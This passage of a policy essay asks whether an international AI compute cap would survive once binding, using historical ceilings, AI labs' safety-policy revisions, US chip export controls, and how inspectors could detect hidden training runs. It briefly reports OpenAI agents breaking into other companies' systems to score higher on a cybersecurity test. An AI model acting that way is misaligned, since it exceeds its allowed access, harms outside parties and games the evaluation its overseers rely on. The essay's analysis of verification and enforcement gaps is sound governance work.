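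A compute cap would avoid this loophole, because it counts all the operations in a training run however many machines share the work. It also has a different purpose. The United States limited computer exports to deny other countries computing power, which became pointless once they could get it elsewhere. If a very large training run is dangerous, it remains dangerous when more people can afford one, and wider access is then a reason for stricter control. But officials would probably still hear the argument that worked in 1999, that nobody can enforce a limit on something so common. It came from American companies that wanted to sell more computers, and AI companies that wanted larger models could make it too.

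### The US debt limit

American law limits how much the federal government may owe, and the limit has been $41.1 trillion since July 2025. Changing it takes an ordinary act of Congress, and Congress has passed one every time it had to. The Treasury Department's *Debt Limit* counts 78 times since 1960 that Congress raised, extended or redefined the limit, 49 under Republican presidents and 29 under Democrats. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 63 laws since 1978.

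The most recent increase followed the usual pattern. Federal debt reached the old limit of $36.1 trillion in early January 2025, according to an updated version of Brookings' *What is the federal debt ceiling?* (2017). The Treasury then used "extraordinary measures", such as postponing certain investments, to keep paying its bills. In May the Treasury secretary warned that these measures would probably run out in August. On 4 July the president signed a law that raised the limit by $5 trillion. The Peterson Foundation's *Debt Ceiling Update* estimates that the government will use up the increase in about two years.

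Congress sometimes suspends the debt limit instead of choosing a new number. It has done so eight times since 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025). When a suspension ends, the limit returns at a level high enough to cover everything borrowed in the meantime.

Congress always gives way because of how the limit works. It does not control spending or taxes, which Congress sets in other laws. Those laws determine how much the government must borrow:

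debt at the end of the year = debt at the start + spending, including interest − revenue.

If US tax and spending laws require more borrowing than the debt limit allows, the government has to break some law. It must either exceed the limit or fail to pay people what it legally owes them, including pensioners, soldiers and its own creditors. The Treasury warns that a default would be unprecedented and would set off a financial crisis. Most ceilings carry a penalty for exceeding them, but keeping to the debt limit would hurt the voters of the politicians who refused to raise it. Those politicians can threaten to refuse, but they have never carried out the threat.

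The debt limit still has some effect, because politicians can demand something in return for raising it. In 2011 House Republicans obtained caps on future spending. The same law raised the limit by $900 billion and let the president add another $1.2 trillion, according to CRFB (2026), a budget watchdog. A country behind in AI could likewise demand chips or access to models in return for letting the leader have a higher compute cap.

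Of the four ceilings, however, the debt limit is the worst guide to whether a compute cap would hold, because the country defaults if Congress does nothing. If governments left a binding compute cap alone, companies would go on training models at the permitted size, and anyone who wanted the cap changed would have to persuade officials to act.

This advantage could shrink if investors had lent companies enormous sums, expecting revenue from larger models to repay the loans. Holding the cap might then bankrupt firms that the government could not easily let fail. The government would be in the same position as the one in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, which has reason to build flood defenses once people have built houses there, even if it had said it would not.

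### Russia and the flank limits

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. Each side could have up to 20,000 tanks, for example. The treaty also set lower limits for the northern flank, which included Norway and northern Russia, and the southern flank, which included Turkey and the Caucasus, so that neither side could mass forces there.

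The Soviet Union broke up a year later. In May 1992 its successor states divided the Soviet allowances, and Russia's share on the flanks was 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces. The flanks covered about half of Russia's territory in Europe, including the North Caucasus, which had been a quiet rear area in 1990 and was now an unstable border. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin asked Western leaders to lift the flank limits. They refused. At the end of 1994 Russia went to war in Chechnya, inside the southern flank.

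The limits became fully binding in November 1995, the treaty's deadline for reducing forces. Russia met its overall limits but openly exceeded those for the flanks. Changing the flank limits required all 30 parties to agree, and they did so about six months later, in May 1996. Their agreement moved several Russian regions out of the flank zone and kept the old limits for the smaller zone that remained. It also gave Russia higher limits for the original zone and three years to meet them.

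| Equipment | Russia's flank limit from 1992 | Limit for the same area from May 1999 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,300 | 1,800 | 38% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,380 | 3,700 | 168% |
| Artillery | 1,680 | 2,400 | 43% |

The largest increase was for armoured vehicles, which Russia was using in Chechnya. In effect, the other parties changed the limits to allow much of what Russia already had there.

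A broader revision failed. In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the two blocs' totals with limits for each country and allowed Russia still more armoured vehicles on the flanks. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as Russia had promised at the same summit. Russia ratified it in 2004 and complained that the old treaty no longer made sense because several former Warsaw Pact countries had joined NATO.

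In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and the suspension took effect that December. The treaty allowed withdrawal on 150 days' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia wanted the flank limits on its territory abolished, among other demands, but it also objected to American plans for missile defences in Europe. It stopped sharing data and accepting inspections. In 2015 it left the treaty's consultative group, and in November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, it completed its withdrawal. NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

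The flank limits probably mattered less to Russia in 2007 than in 1995. By then its forces were well below most of the treaty's limits, and its government said it planned no large build-up. As with Japan in 1934, resentment of unequal terms and the wider breakdown in relations explain Russia's suspension of the treaty better than any immediate need for more weapons.

The other parties still benefited from the 1996 revision. Russia stayed in the treaty for another eleven years, exchanging data and admitting inspectors, and the looser flank limits still placed some restriction on its forces. The parties to a compute cap might make a similar bargain, allowing larger training runs to keep inspectors in the data centres.

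### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Canada had to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level, or about 558 million tonnes a year. When it ratified the protocol in December 2002, its emissions were already well above that limit, and they kept rising for several more years.

Canada's emissions were therefore already above the target, although it had no legal force until January 2008. In 2009, even after a recession, Canada emitted about 690 million tonnes, 17% more than in 1990 and nearly a quarter above the target. The Conservative party, which had opposed ratification, took power in 2006 and made little attempt to meet the target.

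Canada could not easily have had its target changed, because at least three quarters of the parties would have had to adopt and then ratify an amendment, and Canada would have had to consent in writing. In 2006 the parties agreed to add a target for Belarus, but too few ever ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Canada could, however, have complied without cutting its own emissions by buying credits for reductions elsewhere.

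Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced in December 2011 that Canada would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. He said meeting the target would cost C$14 billion, or about C$1,600 for every Canadian family, and achieve little because the United States and China, the two largest emitters, had no obligations under the protocol. The protocol required one year's notice, so Canada's exit took effect on 15 December 2012, just over two weeks before the five-year period ended and before anyone could formally find Canada in breach.

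The C$14 billion cost estimate looks high. If Canada had emitted as much every year as it did in 2009, it would have exceeded its limit by about 660 million tonnes in total, so the estimate works out at C$21 a tonne. Credits from United Nations projects were then selling for well under 10 euros (about C$14) a tonne. At that price the bill would have been below C$9 billion, though a purchase this large might have pushed the price up.

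Canada could also have avoided this cost without leaving. The protocol had no fines. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and Canada had already refused to accept a target for that period. Withdrawing mainly spared Canada a formal ruling that it had broken its promise, along with pressure at home to keep it. Governments may care a good deal about this. Canada gave notice and left rather than simply exceeding its target, which supports Chayes and Chayes's view that states prefer a lawful way out.

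### Does ease of amendment decide the outcome?

| Ceiling | Began to bind | Who had to agree to a change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports to Tier 3 countries | 1996 | The president | Five increases by March 2002 |
| US debt limit | Repeatedly | Congress and the president | 78 changes since 1960 |
| Russia's flank limits | November 1995 | All 30 parties | Loosened in 1996, suspended in 2007, abandoned in 2023 |
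| Canada's Kyoto target | January 2008 | Canada and three quarters of all parties | Withdrawal in December 2012 |

The table suggests that governments raise a ceiling if they can change it easily and otherwise leave the agreement. The naval treaties also fit this pattern. Japan left the treaty whose ratios it could not get changed, and the members of the 1936 treaty used an easy way to raise their limit.

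But the two ceilings that governments kept raising were in domestic laws, and the two they withdrew from were in international treaties. To remove a domestic ceiling, a government has to repeal the law, and the legislature that could repeal it could simply raise the ceiling instead. So the table may only reflect the already known fact that countries can leave treaties.

Russia's case also counts against the rule. The flank limits had the most demanding amendment procedure of the four, yet the parties loosened them within about six months because all of them preferred weaker limits to losing Russia. The later revision failed because of a dispute over Georgia and Moldova. An easier voting rule might not have helped, since most of NATO was holding out. Canada, by contrast, accounted for only about 2% of world emissions, so other countries could carry on without it, and a concession would have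 invited requests from every other country that was behind.

The outcome therefore seems to depend at least as much on how badly the others need the unhappy member as on the formal procedure. The United States and China would each need the other in a compute cap, so even under a treaty that required unanimity, they would probably respond to the first serious crisis by raising the cap. Withdrawal would come later, if the two countries were in conflict over something else.

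Rigid rules still have some value, because a veto can delay an increase for as long as the country that wants it values agreement more than a higher limit. Japan held the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS for nearly two years because the United States wanted its agreement, but Washington then adopted higher limits of its own. No later increase needed another country's consent.

### How representative are these cases?

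Four cases can't establish a rule, and these are not a random sample. A ceiling makes news when politicians fight over it or a country withdraws from it. A binding limit that everyone complies with for decades, despite complaints, gets much less attention, and outsiders can find it hard to tell that it is binding.

If historians notice failed ceilings more often than ones that held, they will overestimate how often ceilings fail. Suppose, for example, that 100 ceilings come to bind and 70 of them hold. If historians notice 60% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will know of 18 failures and 7 successes, and will conclude that 72% of ceilings fail instead of 30%. Some important ceilings did hold after they began to bind, and a fair estimate has to count them.

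The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since governments mostly sign treaties they expect they can keep. This matters for the best available figures on how often countries leave treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the international law scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from about 5,400 multilateral treaties.

That is about 25 withdrawals a year worldwide, or one for every three or four treaties over six decades. But each treaty has several members, and some have nearly 200. If the average were ten, there would have been 54,000 memberships, and countries would have ended about 3% of them. Helfer concludes that withdrawal is uncommon but a regular part of how treaties work. Some withdrawals weren't rejections, since countries often leave an old labour convention because they have joined its replacement.

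A 3% rate is probably far too low for a compute cap that has begun to bind. Most treaties in the count cover matters such as extradition, postal services or technical standards, and rarely require a government to give up something it badly wants. The rate is a reasonable guide to the early years of a headroom cap, but once the cap binds, Japan, Russia and Canada are closer comparisons, though they would suggest too high a rate.

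Helfer's count also leaves out countries that threatened to leave and got what they wanted. He argues that the right to withdraw gives a government more influence over a treaty's terms, and that governments sign more demanding treaties when they know they can leave. His count of withdrawals would not include Russia's 1996 revision, or an increase in a compute cap that the United States or China obtained by threatening to leave. Limits could therefore be raised often even if countries rarely withdraw, and nobody seems to have a comparable count of raised limits.

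## Have limits on AI already been loosened when they began to bind?

No government has had to maintain a compute cap yet, but AI companies and the US government have set other limits on AI in advance and later found them burdensome. Companies promised to hold back models they couldn't make safe, and the government restricted the chips that China could buy. Both have since loosened some of these limits, although Anthropic has also proposed a stricter limit and delayed a large training run.

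### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic called each level of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

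Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a version of that promise. It applied when one of Anthropic's models needed ASL-3 security, which is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model, but Anthropic didn't have that security yet. If a newer model caught up with the first one during pretraining, as measured by effective compute, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". This was a temporary cap on effective compute that Anthropic could lift by building the safeguards.

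Anthropic had already written in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

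Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That same month, just before the security standard took effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that hold its models. The previous version had excluded only a small group of insiders working for foreign states. Anthropic explained that the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not depend much on theft by employees, which may be right.

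The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the structure of the February rewrite.

| Situation | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security isn't ready for a model in training | Pause training until it is | No general duty to pause, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |
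| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | No separate rule | Delay until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | No separate rule | Delay until its own safeguards are as good |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own requirements | No specific duty to delay |

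"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It roughly means that models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI's help with research has doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one company paused and others did not. In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and thresholds that had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available.

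These reasons concern safeguards that Anthropic did not need yet. It had met ASL-3 at what it considered a reasonable cost, but it expected higher levels to be extremely difficult to meet alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore kept the commitment it had already met and rewrote the harder ones before they applied. Governments might likewise raise a headroom cap before any training run reaches it, because raising it then is less embarrassing than doing so later.

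Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft of the rewrite, warned in Time magazine that without thresholds that clearly trigger action, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A compute cap has less of this problem because a training run either exceeds it or doesn't, although the parties can still argue about which operations count.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added a similar escape clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective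 than the other developer's.

The reasoning, much like Anthropic's, was that one company's safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. The last condition was meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It would work between two companies following it, because neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But a third company with weak safeguards would allow both to drop theirs to just above its level. The 1936 naval treaty had the same weakness, since its members raised their limits in response to Japan's building outside the treaty.

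OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also complained that the company had dropped some required tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use) without listing this among its changes. The clause about rivals permits OpenAI to loosen its requirements, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

### American limits on AI chips for China

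In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales to China of the chips best suited to training large models. The limit combined a chip's processing power with the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had about the same processing power as the H100 but slower connections. A year later the department dropped the connection test and set the limit by total processing performance:

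TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

A chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. A compute agreement could weight operations similarly, which would settle some arguments about number formats.

The new limit was a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under these limits. The government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then relented in July.

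On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A Commerce Department rule followed in January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, officials would judge export applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and show that American customers would not go short. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

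| Period | Main performance limit | Nvidia chip designed or approved for China | TPP of that chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | 4,800, if connections were also fast | H800 | about 15,800 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | 4,800 | H20 | about 2,400 |
| From January 2026 | 21,000, with a licence | H200 | about 15,800 |

The 2026 rule let China buy chips with roughly the same processing power as those it could buy in early 2023. By 2026, Nvidia had moved on to its Blackwell chips, which remained over the limit. The American government thus tightened its limit on chip exports and later loosened it, whereas it only ever raised its computer export limits in the 1990s.

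Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that the controls had cost the company nearly all of its Chinese market for AI chips and had helped Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Supporters in the administration added that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents replied that Chinese firms couldn't make chips as good in large numbers, and that the H200 would help China's armed forces and AI companies catch up. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

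Beijing wasn't eager to become dependent either, and at first reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H200. The controls were still in dispute late in the year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in November Amodei backed three bills to strengthen them.

These rules limit what a rival can buy, so they are poor evidence of how long the United States would restrain itself. They do show that a president can set aside a security limit when a large company loses sales and foreign suppliers stand to gain. AI companies stopped by a compute cap could make the same case if a country outside the agreement were training larger models.

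Chip sales to China would also shorten the time a cap held back only the United States. If China's computing power rose from a tenth of America's to a fifth, and the largest runs in both countries grew fivefold a year, Chinese runs would reach the cap 12 months after American ones instead of 17.

### A proposal to lower the threshold

Anthropic has meanwhile proposed a lower compute threshold than the one in a law it supported. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires safety disclosures from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that would start at 10^25 FLOP, but only for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The government would review these criteria at least annually, and Anthropic noted that the compute needed to train a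 dangerous model may fall.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic wanted stricter rules. It had asked only for transparency while the dangers were hypothetical, because it feared that detailed laws would miss the real ones. He writes that "now the risks are clearly here", citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and calls for mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models.

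The lower threshold would make a practical difference because California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses many models near the frontier. McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. American officials raised export limits on computers when better technology made powerful machines common. Anthropic, by contrast, wants to lower a limit because better methods let developers do more with less compute. Aguirre expected that a compute cap would need lowering for the same reason.

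But the proposed line would trigger tests and reports, and developers could still train above it. Anthropic already publishes many of the required documents, so it would give up much less than under a cap. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the line was about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models and could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The spending and revenue thresholds would exempt most startups at first, but Sacks expects the draft bill based on these ideas to cover "most of Silicon Valley" eventually (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

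Safety advocates objected that the draft was too weak. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. They said this condition would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A lower threshold therefore doesn't by itself make a law stricter. The parties to a compute cap could similarly keep the number but weaken the consequences of exceeding it.

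### The delayed training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) provides better evidence of restraint. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

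Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the trends described earlier, the largest training runs grow by about 20% in six weeks, and the best score on Epoch's capability index rises by about 1.6 points. Giving up six weeks of progress is a real sacrifice, but a much smaller one than holding to a cap for several years.

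Part of Anthropic's pretraining pause may not have been a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspects that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would be an egregious deception, and that an employee would probably expose it. Moving the staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how Anthropic used its chips in those weeks.

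A delay doesn't make the run smaller, whatever the motive, and if Nesov's guess in the reply to backslashN is right, the run would still exceed a 10^27 cap. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI also paused its model training after an accident in July 2026, in which its AI agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had caused the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies held back when their rivals were free to continue, and Anthropic did so months after removing its general promise to pause. A company may therefore show more or less restraint than its written policy requires.

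### Would the same parties keep a mutual cap?

A company that makes a unilateral promise gets no restraint from its rivals in return, so it loses none by breaking the promise. Unilateral promises are therefore likely to fail sooner than a reciprocal cap.

Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. *Dario's "Pacing 2.0", a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind Anthropic's competitors too. This suggests that the company is willing to wait four to six times as long if everyone else has to wait as well, as supporters of a treaty would expect. However, it might like the longer wait less once it had to observe it.

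Verification would also help. Anthropic now promises to match its rivals' safeguards if it has strong evidence that those safeguards are strong, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Treaty inspectors could supply that information. A treaty party also couldn't rewrite the rules alone, whereas Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting an outside trust. The company revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, although some of those revisions strengthened outside review.

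Mutual restraint would leave other reasons to loosen the cap. Companies would still lose revenue, and two governments that both want larger models could raise the cap together. The people making the decision may also be less cautious than Anthropic's founders. They were unusually worried about AI, yet the company weakened its central promise before the most demanding parts applied. A government that joined mainly because the cap was far from binding would probably be less willing to keep it once it did bind.

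A cap would also lose much of the benefit of reciprocity if a capable developer stayed outside it. Years after publicly committing themselves to safety, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote an exception in case a rival goes ahead without safeguards. Governments would probably insist on a similar exception, so a cap that left out even one country able to train at the frontier could fail for the same reason as a unilateral promise.

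## Could a government exceed the cap without being caught?

A government could exceed the cap while remaining in the compute agreement. It could do so openly, as Russia did when it exceeded its flank limits in 1995, and wait to see how the other members reacted. It could train the model in secret and claim to comply. Or it could argue that some of the computation doesn't count, which would make an oversized run lawful on paper. Secrecy makes sense only if the other members are unlikely to find out, which depends mostly on how large the run is and where the chips are. But even when rivals discover a breach, they may do nothing, as happened with warships between the world wars.

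### Cruisers over 10,000 tons

The 1922 naval treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons of standard displacement, meaning its weight when ready for sea but without fuel. Japan and Italy both built heavier cruisers. Hall writes that Japan declared its Nachi and Atago classes, begun in the 1920s, at 10,000 tons, but that they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Other published figures for these ships are lower, so the table gives a range.

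| Class | Country | Official tons | Actual or estimated tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachi | Japan | 10,000 | 11,633 to about 13,000 | 16 to 30% |
| Atago | Japan | 10,000 | 11,350 to about 13,000 | 14 to 30% |
| Zara | Italy | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17% |
| Mogami | Japan | 8,500 | about 14,000 | 65% |

The estimate for the Mogami class comes from the US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), a sheet for identifying enemy ships. By then the treaty limits had been out of force for almost six years and Japan had given these cruisers bigger guns, so the estimate doesn't show how heavy they were while the treaties applied.

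False declarations also let Japan understate its total heavy cruiser tonnage, which the treaty limited. If the eight ships of the Nachi and Atago classes each weighed 1,350 to 3,000 tons more than Japan declared, it had roughly 12,000 to 24,000 undeclared tons, equivalent to one or two cruisers.

The treaties relied on each navy to report its own ships. Under the 1930 treaty, a government had a month after starting or finishing a ship to tell the others its displacement, its dimensions and the size of its largest gun. No inspectors checked the reports. Hall still thinks verification was fairly easy for the negotiators, because warships are hard to hide and simple to measure. He thinks enforcement caused more trouble.

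The case of one Italian cruiser supports this view. In August 1936 a fuel tank exploded aboard the *Gorizia*, a Zara-class ship, and the ship went into a British dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined it and concluded that it was over the limit, but Britain made no formal complaint.

Navy General Board, a naval history website, explains such silence by saying that an accusation of cheating was an accusation of breaking international law, with consequences well beyond naval affairs, so the accuser needed solid evidence and didn't have it. This explanation fits Japan better than Italy, since Britain had the *Gorizia* in its own dock. But the cruiser limit had only four months left to run, and Britain wanted Italy to join the new treaty of 1936, so it probably saw little to gain from a quarrel. Hall argues that Western governments trusted Japan as a law-abiding country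 until 1931, and that afterwards it was too late.

The treaties also had no penalties modest enough to fit the offence, such as fines. A government that caught a rival with a cruiser 15% too heavy could build more ships of its own or give notice to end the whole system, and either would have hurt it more than the extra tonnage did. Italy's breach therefore stayed quiet even though the British knew about it.

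Navies also gained from disputed readings of the rules. The 1922 treaty let governments modernise their old battleships within limits. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, report that the United States and Japan used this provision to make their ships substantially better at fighting, while Britain did not. British officials complained that the American changes violated the treaty. By the early 1930s, many American naval officers believed their battle fleet had become superior to Britain's, although the two countries had agreed to equal tonnage.

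### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't reliably work out from a trained model's file how many operations went into training it, so they have to watch the chips instead. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be supervised, and they divide this supervision into three tasks.

One task is to keep supervised chips within the rules. Governments would gather the chips in known data centres, where inspectors could visit and could monitor the equipment by camera and measure its electricity use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a declared training job to check that it was what the developer said. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off and verify that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough, because cutting the power always works. They judge only whether it is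 technically possible, and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and whether either would accept foreign inspectors in its most valuable data centres.

New chips need tracking from the factory to the data centre, which is practical because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could halt its production.

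Koopmanschap and Barten expect the remaining task, finding undeclared chips, to fail first. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the company that owns them. It has traced only 15% to specific buildings, although it looked only for the largest sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of these, which gives a very rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

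Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's cooperation, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one small study, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four that used less. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the study. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

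### How large is a run at the cap?

The time needed for a training run of C FLOP is

weeks = C / (N × s × u × 604,800),

where N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and 604,800 is the number of seconds in a week. The table uses H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second and 40% of full speed. It allows one kilowatt for each chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten do.

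| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 41 weeks |
| 320,000 | 320 megawatts | 13 weeks |
| 700,000 | 700 megawatts | 6 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 megawatts | 4 weeks |

On these assumptions, a training run at the cap uses about 700 gigawatt-hours of electricity, regardless of the number of chips. That is roughly what 65,000 American households use in a year. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time, so a site built in 2026 could be much smaller.

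A secret site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would be nearly useless for breaking a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Even with 100,000 hidden chips, a run would take 41 weeks to reach the cap, and one five times larger would take almost four years. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the lowest estimate given earlier, lawful runs would within about 18 months match the result the larger secret run was meant to achieve. A hidden cluster of a million chips could complete that run in 21 weeks, but it would need as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

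A breach is more likely at a data centre that everyone knows about. Amazon's site at New Carlisle is big enough to exceed the cap, and Amazon would be allowed to operate it under a headroom cap. Governments could also stay within the rules while preparing to exceed the cap. Hall notes that Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the naval limits ended.

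Inspectors at known sites would need a reliable count of what the chips had done. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would have hardware owners report all the computation their hardware performs, in addition to the reports developers would file on their large models. Inspectors could then compare the two records. The *Appendixes* would also require hardware that needs permission to keep running. Inspectors would still have to distinguish one forbidden run from thousands of permitted jobs on the same chips, which is harder than confirming that a building is switched off. A high cap makes this harder because it leaves more large data centres in lawful use.

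### Why a high cap is easier to police than a low one

A high cap makes hidden sites much easier to find. The next table shows what a developer would need to reach various caps in three months, with the same chips as before.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 megawatts |
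| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 3,200 megawatts |

Training runs at the two strictest proposed caps, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, would need less than the 10 megawatts at which the satellite test stopped working. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors enforcing a low cap would therefore have far more buildings to consider, and each would stand out less.

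Better training methods don't reduce this advantage as long as the cap stays where it is. A run that breaks a cap of 10^27 FLOP still takes more than 10^27 operations, however much capability the developer gets from them. Detection becomes harder if governments lower the cap to keep the same capability out of reach. With methods improving threefold a year, they would have to cut it to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two years, and a three-month run at that level needs 36 megawatts instead of 320. The power needed would fall below 10 megawatts after a little over three years, or just under two if methods improve sixfold a year.

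Governments therefore have to choose between a fixed cap, which stays fairly easy to police but permits steadily more capable models, and a falling cap, which restrains capability until inspectors can no longer find the sites. Better chips would make a fixed cap harder to police too. If chips did 32 times as much work per watt as in the table, a three-month run at 10^27 FLOP would also fit within 10 megawatts. That improvement would take many years at the usual pace, so a fixed cap would become hard to police much more slowly than a falling one.

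### Which operations count?

A developer that can't hide a large training run may still be able to argue that the run didn't exceed the cap. Few would bother while the largest runs were far below the cap. Once training runs reached the cap, a ruling on which computation counts toward it could decide whether a company's next model was legal.

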